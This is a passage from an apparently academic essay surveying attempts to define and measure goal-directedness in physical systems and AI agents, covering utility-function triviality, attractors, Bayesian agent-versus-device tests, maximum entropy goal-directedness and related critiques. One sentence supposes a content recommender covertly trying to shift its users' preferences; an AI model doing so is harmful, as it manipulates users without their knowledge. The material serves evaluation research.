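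The recipe resembles Dewey's construction, except that the utility function contains the system's future instead of a copy of the agent's policy. Someone has to know where the marble will go before writing down its supposed goal, so the function adds nothing to the prediction.

The marble now has two utility functions, and they rank some states differently. Compare a marble at rest at *x* = 1 with one passing through the bottom at speed 1.1. L is 1 for the first and 1.21 for the second, so the first state is better by L. The recipe's function is 1.5 for the first and 1.21 for the second, so the second state is better by that function. No observation of the marble could show which ranking is right, because its motion raises both utilities. But the best state is the same under both functions, and under every other Lyapunov function for the marble.

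However, a utility can rise without being maximized. The badly wired thermostat got the highest score any policy could get. The marble's utility never falls, but the marble would settle sooner with twice the friction. If an objector says that the marble did the best it could because no other path was open to it, then by the same argument a stone is an optimizer of everything.

### Conley's theorem

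Lyapunov functions of this kind exist only where there is something stable to approach. In 1978, the mathematician Charles Conley published a proof of a far more general result. It applies to any *flow* (a rule that fixes a system's motion continuously through past and future) on a *compact* state space, roughly one that is bounded and includes its own edges.

A state is *chain recurrent* if the system can get back to it with the help of occasional nudges, however tiny the nudges must be and however long the wait before each one. Conley's theorem is that every flow on a compact space has a continuous function that never rises along any trajectory and always falls outside the chain recurrent states. The negative of this function is a utility that the system never lowers. The parallel objection is strongest here, because the theorem covers every such flow, whether or not anyone would call it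 stable.

A compass needle in thick oil is a simple example. Let θ be its angle from north, and suppose that θ changes at the rate −sin θ. The needle can rest pointing north or, unstably, pointing south. These are the only chain recurrent states, because from any other angle the needle swings toward north and tiny nudges cannot bring it back. The function 1 − cos θ meets the theorem's requirements. It changes at the rate −sin²θ, so it falls from just under 2 near south toward 0 at north.

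If we replace the needle with a clock hand that turns at a steady speed, any function that never rises along the hand's path must be constant. The function has the same value each time the hand returns to 12, so if it fell on the way, it would also have to rise. The frictionless marble repeats the same loop of positions and velocities forever, and tiny nudges are enough to move it from each loop to the next, so Conley's function has the same value in every state. Conley's function is constant whenever a flow is chain recurrent throughout a connected state space.

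A constant utility, like the zero reward, fits the clock hand's motion, but it would fit any other motion equally well. An attractor can be uninformative in the same way. If the whole dial counts as an attractor, the hand ends up in it however it moves.

### Where the parallel breaks down

Banning constant functions works much better for flows than for policies. Every deterministic policy still counts as goal-directed under the ban, but it excludes the clock hand, the frictionless marble and any other flow that is chain recurrent throughout a connected space. For these systems, the only functions of the kind Conley's theorem provides are constant.

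"Any stable system has attractors" is a narrower claim than "any behavior maximizes some utility function", because many systems are not stable. A ball on an endless slope keeps rolling, and a frictionless pendulum keeps whatever swing it starts with. An attractor-based definition can even exclude things that do have goals. Rosenblueth and colleagues described patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings from side to side in ever larger movements as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. Machines behave the same way when their feedback overcorrects. The patient clearly has a goal, but the hand is moving away from it. A definition based on maximizing some utility function excludes no deterministic system, so it cannot wrongly exclude one that has a goal.

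Some systems lack attractors, but most of the ones that worried Taylor and Nagel have them. The compass needle, the damped pendulum and the marble in a real bowl all do, as does a cup of tea cooling to room temperature. Friction and heat loss are so common that most everyday objects settle into an attractor. An attractor need not be reachable from many starting states, which is why Alex Flint's later definition of an optimizing system also requires a large basin of attraction.

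Of the three charges, universality is the most important to the utility objection, and a theorem supports it. Non-uniqueness is a close second, since the same behavior can maximize functions that have no best outcome in common. Universality is also the most important charge in the attractor objection, but only in the weaker form that far too many systems qualify. Non-uniqueness matters less here, because all the marble's Lyapunov functions have their best state at the bottom of the bowl.

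The second, more serious objection to defining goal-directedness by attractors is that whether a system has one depends on an arbitrary choice about what to count as part of the system. The marble stops because friction turns its motion into heat in the bowl and the air. If an observer counts every molecule of the bowl and the air as part of the system, the system is closed. A closed system conserves volume in its state space, so it has no attractor smaller than the whole range of states open to it. The marble still comes to rest at the bottom, but it has an attractor only if the observer leaves the heat out of the system.

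## How stance-based accounts use simplicity

Dennett agreed that anyone could describe a lectern as a believer, but he refused to count it as one because the description doesn't help anyone predict what the lectern will do. Everybody already knew that it would stay where it was, and he had chosen its belief and desire to fit that behavior. By contrast, an observer who treats a chess opponent as wanting to win can predict moves that would otherwise surprise them.

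Dennett also had rules for attributing beliefs and desires, which an observer can apply before seeing what a system does. The observer should assume that the system believes whatever truths are relevant to its interests and available from its experience. It should also be assumed to have basic desires, such as those for food, comfort and survival, and to want the best means of satisfying them. A false belief or a bizarre desire needs a special story about how the system came to have it. The lectern has no experience and no needs, so the rules give an observer nothing to attribute. Its supposed desire to stay at the center of the civilized world was inferred from the same behavior that the desire was meant to predict.

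The gain can depend on who is predicting, as in Shah's example of the laptop. Dennett thought it would be intolerable if something were a believer from one person's point of view but not from a cleverer person's. A stance-based account therefore needs a measure of the gain that doesn't depend on the predictor's ability. The usual candidate is description length, as in Fernandez's shortest-program test. On this view, a system has a goal if the goal predicts its behavior better, relative to the length of the goal's description, than a mechanical description does.

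### A stone, a thermostat and a Go program

Orseau and colleagues illustrate the idea with three of Dennett's examples. One is a thrown stone, which follows a parabola. The hypothesis that the stone wants to reach the ground predicts that it will come down, but not that it will take this path, so the observer has to add an explanation of the parabola. Newton's laws predict the path directly.

One short goal does predict the stone's parabola, but only for someone who already knows where the stone will be at the end, and when. The goal is "It wants to keep its action small", which is about as short as Newton's laws. *Action* is a quantity calculated from the stone's kinetic and potential energy. Among all the paths from the same start to the same finish in the same time, the stone takes the one with the smallest action.

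A thermostat is a borderline case. "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating" describes it as a device, and "keep the temperature close to the setting" describes it as an agent. The two descriptions are about equally long and predict its behavior about equally well.

Dennett noted that little ties the thermostat's goal to temperature. With a different sensor and switch, the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. He imagined improving it until it could recognize shivering people, choose a fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer. Such a machine would be hard to use for anything except heating a room. It would also be much less of a borderline case when judged by description length, because every improvement lengthens the description of the mechanism, while the goal is still to keep the room warm.

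The third example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A mechanical description of the network consists mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. The network can choose strong moves by reacting only to the current position, without searching through possible continuations, so a system doesn't have to plan in order to count as an agent on this account.

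However, the comparison depends on how long the observer watches. The list of numbers predicts every move exactly, while the goal predicts only that each move will probably be good. Suppose the list takes 100 million bits and the goal leaves an average of two bits of uncertainty about each move. After 50 million moves, the uncertainty adds up to 100 million bits, and from then on the list is the better description. The same eventually happens with any goal that leaves some uncertainty at every step. The Go network therefore looks like an agent over any record of games that a person could study, but not over an unlimited one.

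### Comparing the two descriptions

Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a calculation. They assume that the observer, a computer program, has already identified the system and has access to its inputs and outputs at each step. The program compares two hypotheses: that the system is a device and that it is an agent.

For the device hypothesis, the observer lists possible input-output rules. Each rule *d* gives the probability of the system's outputs given its inputs, and each has a weight *w*, with the weights adding up to 1. The *device mixture* is the weighted average of these probabilities:

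M_device(outputs | inputs) = Σ w_d × d(outputs | inputs).

For the agent hypothesis, the observer lists possible utility functions instead. For each one, it uses a model of the system's environment to work out the best action at every step. It assumes that the agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Since it doesn't know ε, it averages over all values from 0 to 1. The *agent mixture* is the weighted average over all the utility functions on the list.

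The observer starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of one half. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent:

P(agent | behavior) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

The most general version gives more weight to simpler rules and utility functions. One with a description of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. A goal that takes 20 bits to describe starts with about a thousandth of the weight of one that takes 10.

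### A triangle and four balloons

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). They chose the triangle's moves themselves and then calculated which description fitted better.

The agent mixture gives equal weight to four goals, one for each balloon. The device mixture contains rules that depend only on what is in the cell ahead (a wall, empty floor or one of the four balloons) and which way the triangle last moved. That makes 6 × 4 = 24 situations. A deterministic device assigns one of four moves to each situation, so there are 4²⁴ such devices, or about 280 trillion. The mixture also includes devices that sometimes deviate from their rule.

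As an example of the scoring, suppose the triangle is already moving right across empty floor and takes ten more steps to the right, toward the magenta balloon. Suppose also that moving right is never a best move toward any other balloon. If the observer treats the triangle as a device, it is in the same situation at every step. At first the observer has no idea what it will do and gives each move a probability of 1/4. After seeing it go right once, the observer raises the probability of "right" to 2/5, then to 3/6, and so on up to 10/13 for the tenth step. The product of the ten probabilities is 1/286.

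If the triangle is an agent that wants the magenta balloon, it has made the best move ten times out of ten. The probability of doing so is (1 − ε)¹⁰, which averages 1/11 over all values of ε. Magenta is one of four equally likely goals, so the agent mixture gives the walk a probability of about 1/44. The probability that the triangle is an agent is then (1/44) / (1/44 + 1/286), or about 87 percent.

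The results for five actual runs are below. Each number is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a mixture gave to the run, so a lower number means a better fit. A difference of 1 means one mixture gave the run about 2.7 times the probability that the other did.

| Run | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Moving in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Direct path to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
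| Slow path to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The first four results match what most people would expect. The circling run lasted 25 steps, so an observer who gave each move a probability of 1/4 would have scored 25 × ln 4, or about 34.7. The device mixture scores far better than that, and the agent mixture scores worse. The odds are hundreds of millions to one in favor of the circling triangle being a device.

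On the slow path, the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that it could have reached in 36. The odds in favor of the agent description are nevertheless about 98,000 to 1, compared with about 940 to 1 for the direct path, because a longer run provides more evidence even if the triangle wastes many of its moves. The calculation therefore shows how confident an observer should be that the agent description is better, not how single-mindedly the triangle pursues its goal.

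The calculation can also favor a hypothesis that predicts worse than guessing. In the random run, guessing would have scored 138.6 over the 100 steps, slightly better than either mixture. The calculation still gives a 92 percent probability that the triangle is a device, because it allows only two hypotheses and the agent mixture fits even worse than the device mixture.

### How length defeats the indicator utility function

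The badly wired thermostat shows how the simplicity prior penalizes an indicator utility function. The electrician tossed a coin for each of its six settings, two for the first step and four for the second. Listing these settings in a device description takes 6 bits. The agent description uses the same 6 bits, plus more to turn them into a utility function. If that takes 5 extra bits, the agent description starts with 1/32 of the device description's weight. Both predict the thermostat perfectly, so observation never changes the ratio. If these are the only two descriptions, the probability that the thermostat is an agent stays at 1/33, or about 3 percent. The lectern also gets a low probability of being an agent, because "it stays put" is shorter than any description of its goals.

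If the observer allows every possible program as a device, there is a limit to how much more probable the agent hypothesis can become than the device hypothesis. One of those programs plans its actions using a goal, a model of the environment and a general procedure for finding the best action, which Orseau and colleagues call an "interpreter". The observer can therefore describe any agent as a device by adding only the interpreter to the agent description. If the interpreter is 200 bits long, the agent hypothesis can never be more than 2²⁰⁰ times as probable as the device hypothesis, however long the observer watches. The indicator function sets a limit in the other direction, because it turns any deterministic device into an agent with only a few extra bits (ignoring the allowance for mistakes). Both limits depend on the programming language.

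Orseau and colleagues suggest a *speed prior*, which gives less weight to programs that take longer to run. A device that plans then loses weight for the time it spends planning, so the interpreter helps it much less. But this creates the opposite problem. The agent mixture loses no weight for planning, because the observer works out the best actions and the prior doesn't count that time. If every device can also be written as an agent, everything may look like an agent.

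Suppose a device takes 1,000 units of time to look up its actions in a 1,000-bit table, and the prior divides each program's weight by its running time. The device description's weight is then divided by 1,000, which is equivalent to making it about 10 bits longer. An agent description that uses an indicator function containing the same table avoids this penalty and needs only 5 extra bits, so it gets more weight.

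To compensate, Orseau and colleagues propose doubling the penalty on goals, for example with a weight of 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ. The indicator function then loses another 1,000 bits, and the device is clearly favored. But the theory doesn't require a factor of two, and 1.1 would be enough in this example. A larger factor counts against every goal that takes many words to state, including a person's wish for a small house near the sea with room for a piano.

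The gridworld experiments don't test any of this, because all four goals have the same weight regardless of length and none is an indicator function. The experiments show that the comparison gives sensible answers once somebody has chosen a sensible list of goals.

### What the observer has to choose

The list of goals affects the results. Orseau and colleagues note that someone might describe the triangle that turns at walls as wanting to avoid them, but argue that this appearance of agency goes away once we see that a simple reactive rule explains the behavior. However, wall avoidance was not one of the four goals, so the agent score of 45.55 shows only that "it wants a balloon" is a bad description of the run. A fair comparison would add "it wants to avoid walls" to the list and check whether it predicts the turns as well as the rule does.

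In another run, the triangle heads for the magenta balloon but turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. The device mixture scores 64.49. The agent mixture scores 92.14 if agents must keep the same goal throughout, which makes the triangle look like a device, but 30.30 if they may change goals, which makes it look like an agent. There is a good argument for allowing changes of goal in this case, since people do change their minds, and if a run contains no change, allowing for one adds at most ln(*t* + 1) to the score after *t* steps, or about 4.6 after a hundred.

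The class of devices matters just as much. The triangle's devices cannot detect a balloon until it is directly ahead. A device that could smell the magenta balloon from a distance might follow the rule "step toward the stronger smell", which would predict much of the direct path. Leaving such devices out makes the agent description look better.

The ten-step walk shows a related problem. A wind-up car pointed at the magenta balloon would take the same ten steps and get the same 87 percent probability of being an agent. If it started farther away and took 30 steps, the odds that it is an agent would rise to 44 to 1. This is because the device mixture divides its probability among all four moves, while the agent mixture has only one unknown, how often the triangle makes mistakes. An observer could correct the error by turning the car around, because it would then drive away from the balloon.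 So the result also depends on which situations the observer tests, even when the two lists are fixed.

Levine considers the intentional stance increasingly useful for describing and predicting AI agents, but researchers who want to apply it to larger systems face the same choices. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) point out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds, and they propose a measure that is easier to compute. It compares two ways of producing a policy. The first picks a policy at random, and the second picks a reward function at random and then finds a nearly optimal policy for it. A policy's score is its probability under the second method divided by its probability under the first.

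For example, imagine a robot that can stay in its room or move to the only other room. It has four possible policies, so picking one at random gives each a probability of 1/4. If the rooms instead have random rewards, the best policy is always to go to the better room and stay. "Go to the first room and stay" and "go to the second room and stay" each have a probability of 1/2 and a score of 2. "Always stay" and "always move" score 0.

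This measure doesn't use description length, but it handles the indicator function in a similar way. A policy's score depends on how many reward functions it suits, so fitting a single one is not enough. The scores also depend on what counts as a goal. If the random rewards were for particular moves instead of rooms, "always stay" and "always move" would get positive scores.

Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to estimate such scores in randomly generated worlds with ten states. The policies that scored highly tended to stay put less and reach more states. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned copies of the language model Llama-2-7B on math problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or part of a word) and others from only one random token per sequence. A classifier could use the copies' internal activity to distinguish the two groups, even after fine-tuning on a different set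 of problems. Xu and Rivera treat learning from one token as analogous to having a goal that rewards only a few states. The analogy is loose. The result shows that the classifier can detect how a model was trained, but it doesn't show that the model has a goal.

### Two classes of system or two descriptions

McGregor and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that Orseau and colleagues assume agents and non-agents already form two well-defined classes and then look for a way to tell which class a system belongs to. McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal in some imagined world, which casts doubt on whether behavior could distinguish the two classes. They regard a mechanical description and a description in terms of goals as two kinds of explanation of the same behavior, not as competing hypotheses.

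If they are right, it is odd to apply Bayes' rule here. The probabilities of "agent" and "device" add up to 1 only if a system must be exactly one of the two. A cup of coffee can be both hot and sweet, so nobody would calculate the probability that it is hot rather than sweet. The thermostat seems similar, since it both starts heating when the room is cold and keeps the room near its setting.

A defender can reply by reading the results as description lengths instead of probabilities. Orseau and colleagues themselves say that the negative logarithms can be interpreted as complexities. On this reading, the result for the circling triangle means that the device description of its moves is about 28 bits shorter than the agent description, which can be true even if both descriptions are correct. The defender then needs only two classes of description, not two classes of system, and can add that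 a simplicity prior ranks the goals and beliefs that the theorem treats alike.

Under this defense, one can no longer claim that a system simply is or isn't an agent, only that one description of it is shorter than the other by some number of bits. The theorem also still means that behavior alone can't decide between two descriptions that predict it equally well, so the result depends entirely on the weights that the observer chose beforehand. If the gap between the descriptions is thousands of bits, two observers with moderately different weights will still agree on which is shorter. But they may never agree on whether an ordinary thermostat is better described as an agent or a device, however long they watch it.

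## Limiting what a goal may be about

A second reply excludes some goals outright, whereas the simplicity reply allows every goal but gives the contrived ones little weight. The indicator utility function that makes the badly wired thermostat count as a maximizer refers to the thermostat's own actions at every step, so a definition could require goals to be about something else, such as the temperature of the room. MacDermott and colleagues restrict goals in this way and mention a penalty on complex utility functions as the alternative. A definition of this kind still needs an account of what goals may be about and a justification for that restriction.

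### Broome on when two outcomes differ

The philosopher John Broome found the same problem in the theory of rational preference. His example is Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But Maurice would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and sit in his living room. His preferences form a circle, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom of transitivity rules out.

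Maurice can defend himself as the parent with one sweet could, by splitting one outcome into two: staying at home when he could have gone to Rome, which is pleasant, and staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering, which is cowardly. He ranks the pleasant stay at home first, then Rome, then mountaineering, then the cowardly stay at home, so his preferences are no longer circular.

But anyone with intransitive preferences can use this defense. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, imagines an investor, Herb, who wants only the highest return but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. If Herb counts "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as different outcomes, his preferences become transitive too. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome concluded that transitivity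 rules out no preferences if people may divide outcomes however they like.

Broome's remedy is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice is such a difference if staying at home really would be cowardly, but a difference in Herb's labels presumably is not. The drawback is that applying the rule requires judging whether single preferences are rational. Broome used the rule against moderate followers of Hume, who hold, as *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) explains, that no preference is irrational by itself and that rationality forbids only certain combinations.

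Others have looked for a rule that assumes less. James Dreier proposed asking Maurice about a choice he could never face, between mountaineering and staying at home *as if* Rome had been the alternative. If he prefers staying at home, his preferences are consistent after all. Filipović replies that Herb could easily pass the same test. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, holds that decision theory presupposes a description that includes everything relevant to the agent, and leaves it to a separate theory to determine which descriptions are legitimate. But which shares are on offer together is relevant to Herb. Filipović concludes from these failures that a rule that defers to the agent's own interests excludes almost nothing, while a rule that overrides them needs a further theory of what is worth caring about.

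Both options look worse when used to define goal-directedness. Maurice can at least tell people what matters to him, but nobody can consult a thermostat's interests to decide which outcomes to count, because the definition is supposed to settle whether it has any. A rule about what it is rational to care about would exclude systems with foolish goals, such as a chess program built to lose.

### What a ban on history excludes

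Researchers in reinforcement learning usually restrict themselves to *Markov* reward functions, which assign a number to the current state, perhaps together with the action taken there and the state that follows, but cannot depend on anything earlier. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked whether such functions can express every task. One kind of task they considered is a set of acceptable policies. A reward function expresses that task if every policy in the set is optimal and every other policy is worse.

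"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" proves that no Markov reward can express some tasks, such as moving across a grid in any direction as long as the direction never changes. To see why, suppose a machine visits two rooms in turn and presses a red or a blue button in each, and the task is to press a different color in each room. Red-then-blue and blue-then-red are both acceptable, so they must earn the same total, say 10 each. The two unacceptable policies, red-then-red and blue-then-blue, earn the same four rewards in different pairs, so their totals also add up to 20. Neither may exceed 10, so both equal 10 and tie with the acceptable policies. Breaking the tie would require the reward for the second press to depend on the first, but a Markov reward here depends only on the current room and the button pressed there.

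Abel and colleagues proved the same for tasks that rank policies or rank sequences of events. They also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. Nearly every setting had some inexpressible sets, and the share of inexpressible sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that the 2021 proofs give only a counterexample for each kind of task, and that later papers supply necessary and sufficient conditions.

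So restricting the class of goals does exclude something, but the restriction is much weaker for single policies, which are what the triviality objection concerns. For any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, a Markov reward can give 1 for the action the policy takes in that state and 0 for any other. That policy is then optimal, and any other optimal policy differs from it only in states the system never reaches, so the constantly twitching robot still qualifies as goal-directed.

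The badly wired thermostat is different because its response to a cold reading at the second step depends on the first reading. If the state consists of the step number and the latest reading, a Markov reward can make this thermostat optimal only if it gives "on" and "off" equal value when the second reading is cold, which makes other policies optimal too. But if the observer adds the first reading to the state, a Markov reward can again make the thermostat uniquely optimal, so what a ban on history excludes depends on how the state is defined.

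Banning goals about actions has more effect. In Xu and Rivera's two-room world, no reward that depends only on the room makes either "always move" or "always stay" uniquely optimal.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues build this kind of restriction into a score called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. The observer starts with a causal model, which lists variables and specifies which influence which. For the mouse, the variables are the position of the cheese, the direction the mouse runs and whether it gets the cheese. The observer then picks the decision (the direction) and the *target variables* (cheese or no cheese), and considers only utility functions defined on the targets.

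The observer next needs to predict what a system optimizing a given utility function would do. Because such a system may pursue its goal imperfectly, MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of expected utility that some policy could reach, and for each level take the policy that reaches it with the highest *entropy*, or randomness. This policy describes an agent that is exactly that good at pursuing the goal and has no other tendencies. For a single choice, it gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β measures competence. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more reliably.

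The score of a policy π with respect to a utility function U is

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ ( ln π′(action) − ln(1/n) ) ].

Here π′ ranges over the maximum entropy policies for U, *n* is the number of actions available at a decision, and the sum is over all decisions. The first logarithm measures how well π′ predicts what the system does, and the second measures how well random guessing would. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

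In the earlier example, the mouse runs toward the cheese with probability 0.8, and the utilities are 1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese. The model predicts that the mouse will run toward the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β). The prediction is best when this probability equals 0.8, which happens at β = ln 2. The average log probability of the mouse's choice is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½ = −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19 nats. If the mouse always runs toward the cheese, the best prediction assigns that choice probability 1, which has a log probability of 0, so the score is 0.69 nats. A mouse that runs either way with equal probability scores 0.

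The hesitant mouse therefore gets partial credit, though it failed the test of unique optimality. A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success, and they note that a minus sign could distinguish the two. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because halving β then gives the same predictions. If the observer doesn't know the utility function, the score is the highest that any utility function of the targets achieves. When the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three functions to try: wanting the cheese, avoiding it and not caring.

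### Two experiments beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the score in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right corner without stepping onto the cliff between them. With probability 0.3, wind carries it one square farther up than it intended. It receives 10 points in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else. They computed one score using this reward function and another by searching for the function of the agent's position that scores highest, with a small neural network representing the function.

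In the first experiment, the agent followed the best policy but took a random action with probability ε. These are some of the results, in nats:

| ε | Actual reward | Best function found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall almost to zero as the behavior becomes random, as they should. The gap between the columns is harder to interpret. At ε = 0.1 the agent follows the actual reward nine times out of ten, yet some other function predicts its behavior far better. The likely reason is that a maximum entropy agent makes serious mistakes much less often than minor ones, whereas this agent makes mistakes just as often beside the cliff as far away from it. The search can find a function under which those mistakes are minor.

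In the second experiment, the agent always followed an optimal policy, and the goal region grew from one square to four.

| Goal squares | Actual reward | Best function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues explain the fall in the first column by the task becoming easier. More policies do well on it, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at it. The figures bear this out up to three squares, but the score rises again at four. (With one square, the search found nothing as good as the actual reward. It can miss the best function, so its result is only a lower bound.)

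The second column stays high because the agent heads for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the actual reward does. With four squares, the agent scores almost twice as high for this narrower goal as for the goal its policy optimizes. The measure therefore picks out the goal that better predicts the agent's path, even though the policy was meant to achieve a different one.

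### Keeping the actions out

MacDermott and colleagues avoid triviality by letting the observer choose targets that leave out the system's actions. They acknowledge that if the targets include the actions and the class of utility functions is rich enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. The badly wired thermostat makes two decisions with two options each, so for a goal about its own readings and switching it scores 2 ln 2, or 1.39 nats, the same as a working thermostat.

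They add that scoring a language model against the text it outputs would not be very insightful. The ban can also be hard to apply to a language model, because each word it writes becomes part of the text it reads next. The text is both its action and the state of its world, so a goal about "the state of the conversation" is also about its actions. The same problem arises wherever actions leave traces in the environment. A mouse that crosses wet sand leaves tracks, and a utility function of the tracks can single out its exact route.

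The observer also can't choose the variables by picking those with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if certain variables carry all of a decision's influence on a target, the system scores at least as high for those variables as for the target. For example, an agent that aims at something next week must also appear to aim at whatever has to happen tomorrow to bring it about. The score therefore never falls as the observer moves the target back along the chain of causes toward the decision. The chain ends at the actions themselves, together with the inputs they respond to. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for those variables, so an observer guided only by the score would never have a reason to prefer any other target.

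### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard, who doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, test the measure with three variations on the mouse. The relevant defense is the proposition that a system scores 0 for any utility function it cannot affect. The proof is that if the system's decisions make no difference to the utility, every policy has the same expected utility. The most random policy with that expected utility chooses uniformly at random, so the best prediction is no better than a guess and the score is 0.

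In one variation, the maze contains no cheese. Every route is then equally good for getting cheese, and Rajcic and Søgaard object that aimless wandering looks the same as pursuing it. The proof covers this case and gives a score of 0. They correctly reply that 0 is also the highest score any behavior could get in that maze, so it does not show that the mouse lacks the goal. A hungry mouse that searches every corner of an empty maze scores 0, and so does a sleeping mouse. The measure no longer assigns a goal to everything, but it fails to detect a goal that most people would recognize.

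The proposition also rules out the cheese-craving stone, provided that the observer's model gives the stone no options. But suppose the model allows three movements (left, right and none) because a kick could send the stone either way. The stone always stays still, which the goal of staying where it is predicts perfectly, so it scores ln 3 (1.10 nats), the maximum for three options. The proposition does not rule out this goal, because in this model the stone's movement affects where it ends up. Dennett's lectern could count as goal-directed for the same reason. To prevent this, the observer has to distinguish what a thing can do from what can happen to it.

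Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that the measure in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) might handle such cases. It compares an agent's performance on a task with what the agent could achieve by fully using its capabilities, on a scale where 0 is random performance and 1 is full use. A weak agent that does its best can therefore get the top score. But the stone's random performance and best possible performance are the same, so 0 and 1 mark the same point. The measure also requires someone to specify the task in advance.

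In the last variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it runs. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether the proposition applies depends on how one formalizes the case, since the mouse's choices could lead to different states with the same utility. The proof needs only equal expected utilities, so the mouse scores 0 for falling into the hole even if the states along the way differ. The formalization still matters, because if the targets include the side from which the mouse falls in, a mouse that always runs left scores 0.69 for wanting to fall in from the left.

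None of this helps decide how finely to specify a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how to tell a player who wants to win a tennis match from one who wants to win it in less than a certain time. Both players can affect both results, so the proposition excludes neither goal. If all the cheese in a maze is cheddar, "get cheese" and "get cheddar" are the same utility function in that maze, so they receive the same score. When a broader and a narrower goal have different utility functions, the measure gives a higher score to the one that predicts better, which in CliffWorld was the narrower one.

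### Choosing variables without knowing the goal

Anyone who already knows that the mouse wants cheese will choose cheese as the target, and a high score will then confirm it. A definition that depended on this knowledge would not help much with unfamiliar systems.

An observer can sometimes choose the target for reasons other than how well it fits the system's behavior. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender suspected of trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown direction. The suspicion is reason enough to make those preferences the target, whatever the recommender's actual goal. A high score would then be informative, because the observer didn't choose the target to fit the recommender's behavior. A low score would be much less informative, because the recommender might be aiming at something that the observer didn't measure. MacDermott and colleagues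 accordingly describe the score as the evidence that a set of variables provides about a policy's goal-directedness.

A general ban on goals about actions can also be justified without knowing what the goal is, because "it wants to do what it does" predicts nothing that a list of its actions would not. But the ban is too broad, since it would also exclude a dancer's goals about her own movements and the goal of not speaking held by a monk who has taken a vow of silence. Broome's rule would presumably allow both, because it is reasonable to care about such things, but it relies on a judgment about what is worth wanting.

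Experiments can narrow the choice further. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), behavioral experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent behaves optimally and generalizes perfectly to new environments, and if the observer sees everything and can design the environments. Even then, experimenters will test only the distinctions they have thought of, such as whether an agent in a maze seeks cheddar or any cheese.

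Researchers can therefore justify their choice of variables in advance when asking whether a system is aiming at some particular thing. The choice is much harder to justify when asking whether the system has any goal at all, because the answer then depends on a list of things that goals may be about, and researchers can't determine that list from behavior alone. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that researchers might be able to determine it by reverse-engineering a neural network well enough to see which variables it is directed at, but in 2024 they judged that this work was still at an early stage.

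## How dynamical accounts use basin size and robustness

Defenders of dynamical accounts accept that attractors are common, but reply that few systems reach a small target from a wide range of starting states and keep heading for it through many kinds of disturbance. A marble returns to the bottom of its bowl after a push, but a ruler wedged across its path stops it, whereas a hungry mouse would go around the ruler to reach food.

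### Nagel's independent variables

Nagel hoped to exclude the marble altogether by requiring that a system's variables be independent of each other. A pendulum fails this requirement because the bob's distance from its resting place determines the force pulling it back at that moment. The regulation of water in the blood meets it because the rate at which the kidneys remove water does not determine the rate at which the muscles release it.

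Here "independent" means that no known law of nature connects the variables. Patrick Suppes, who studied under Nagel, explains in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (2012) that Nagel accepted that what counts as goal-directed therefore depends partly on the current state of science. Nagel had similarly noted in 1961 that before Newton, people regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed because they thought each was seeking its natural place. He left open whether the distinction always has "an identifiable objective basis".

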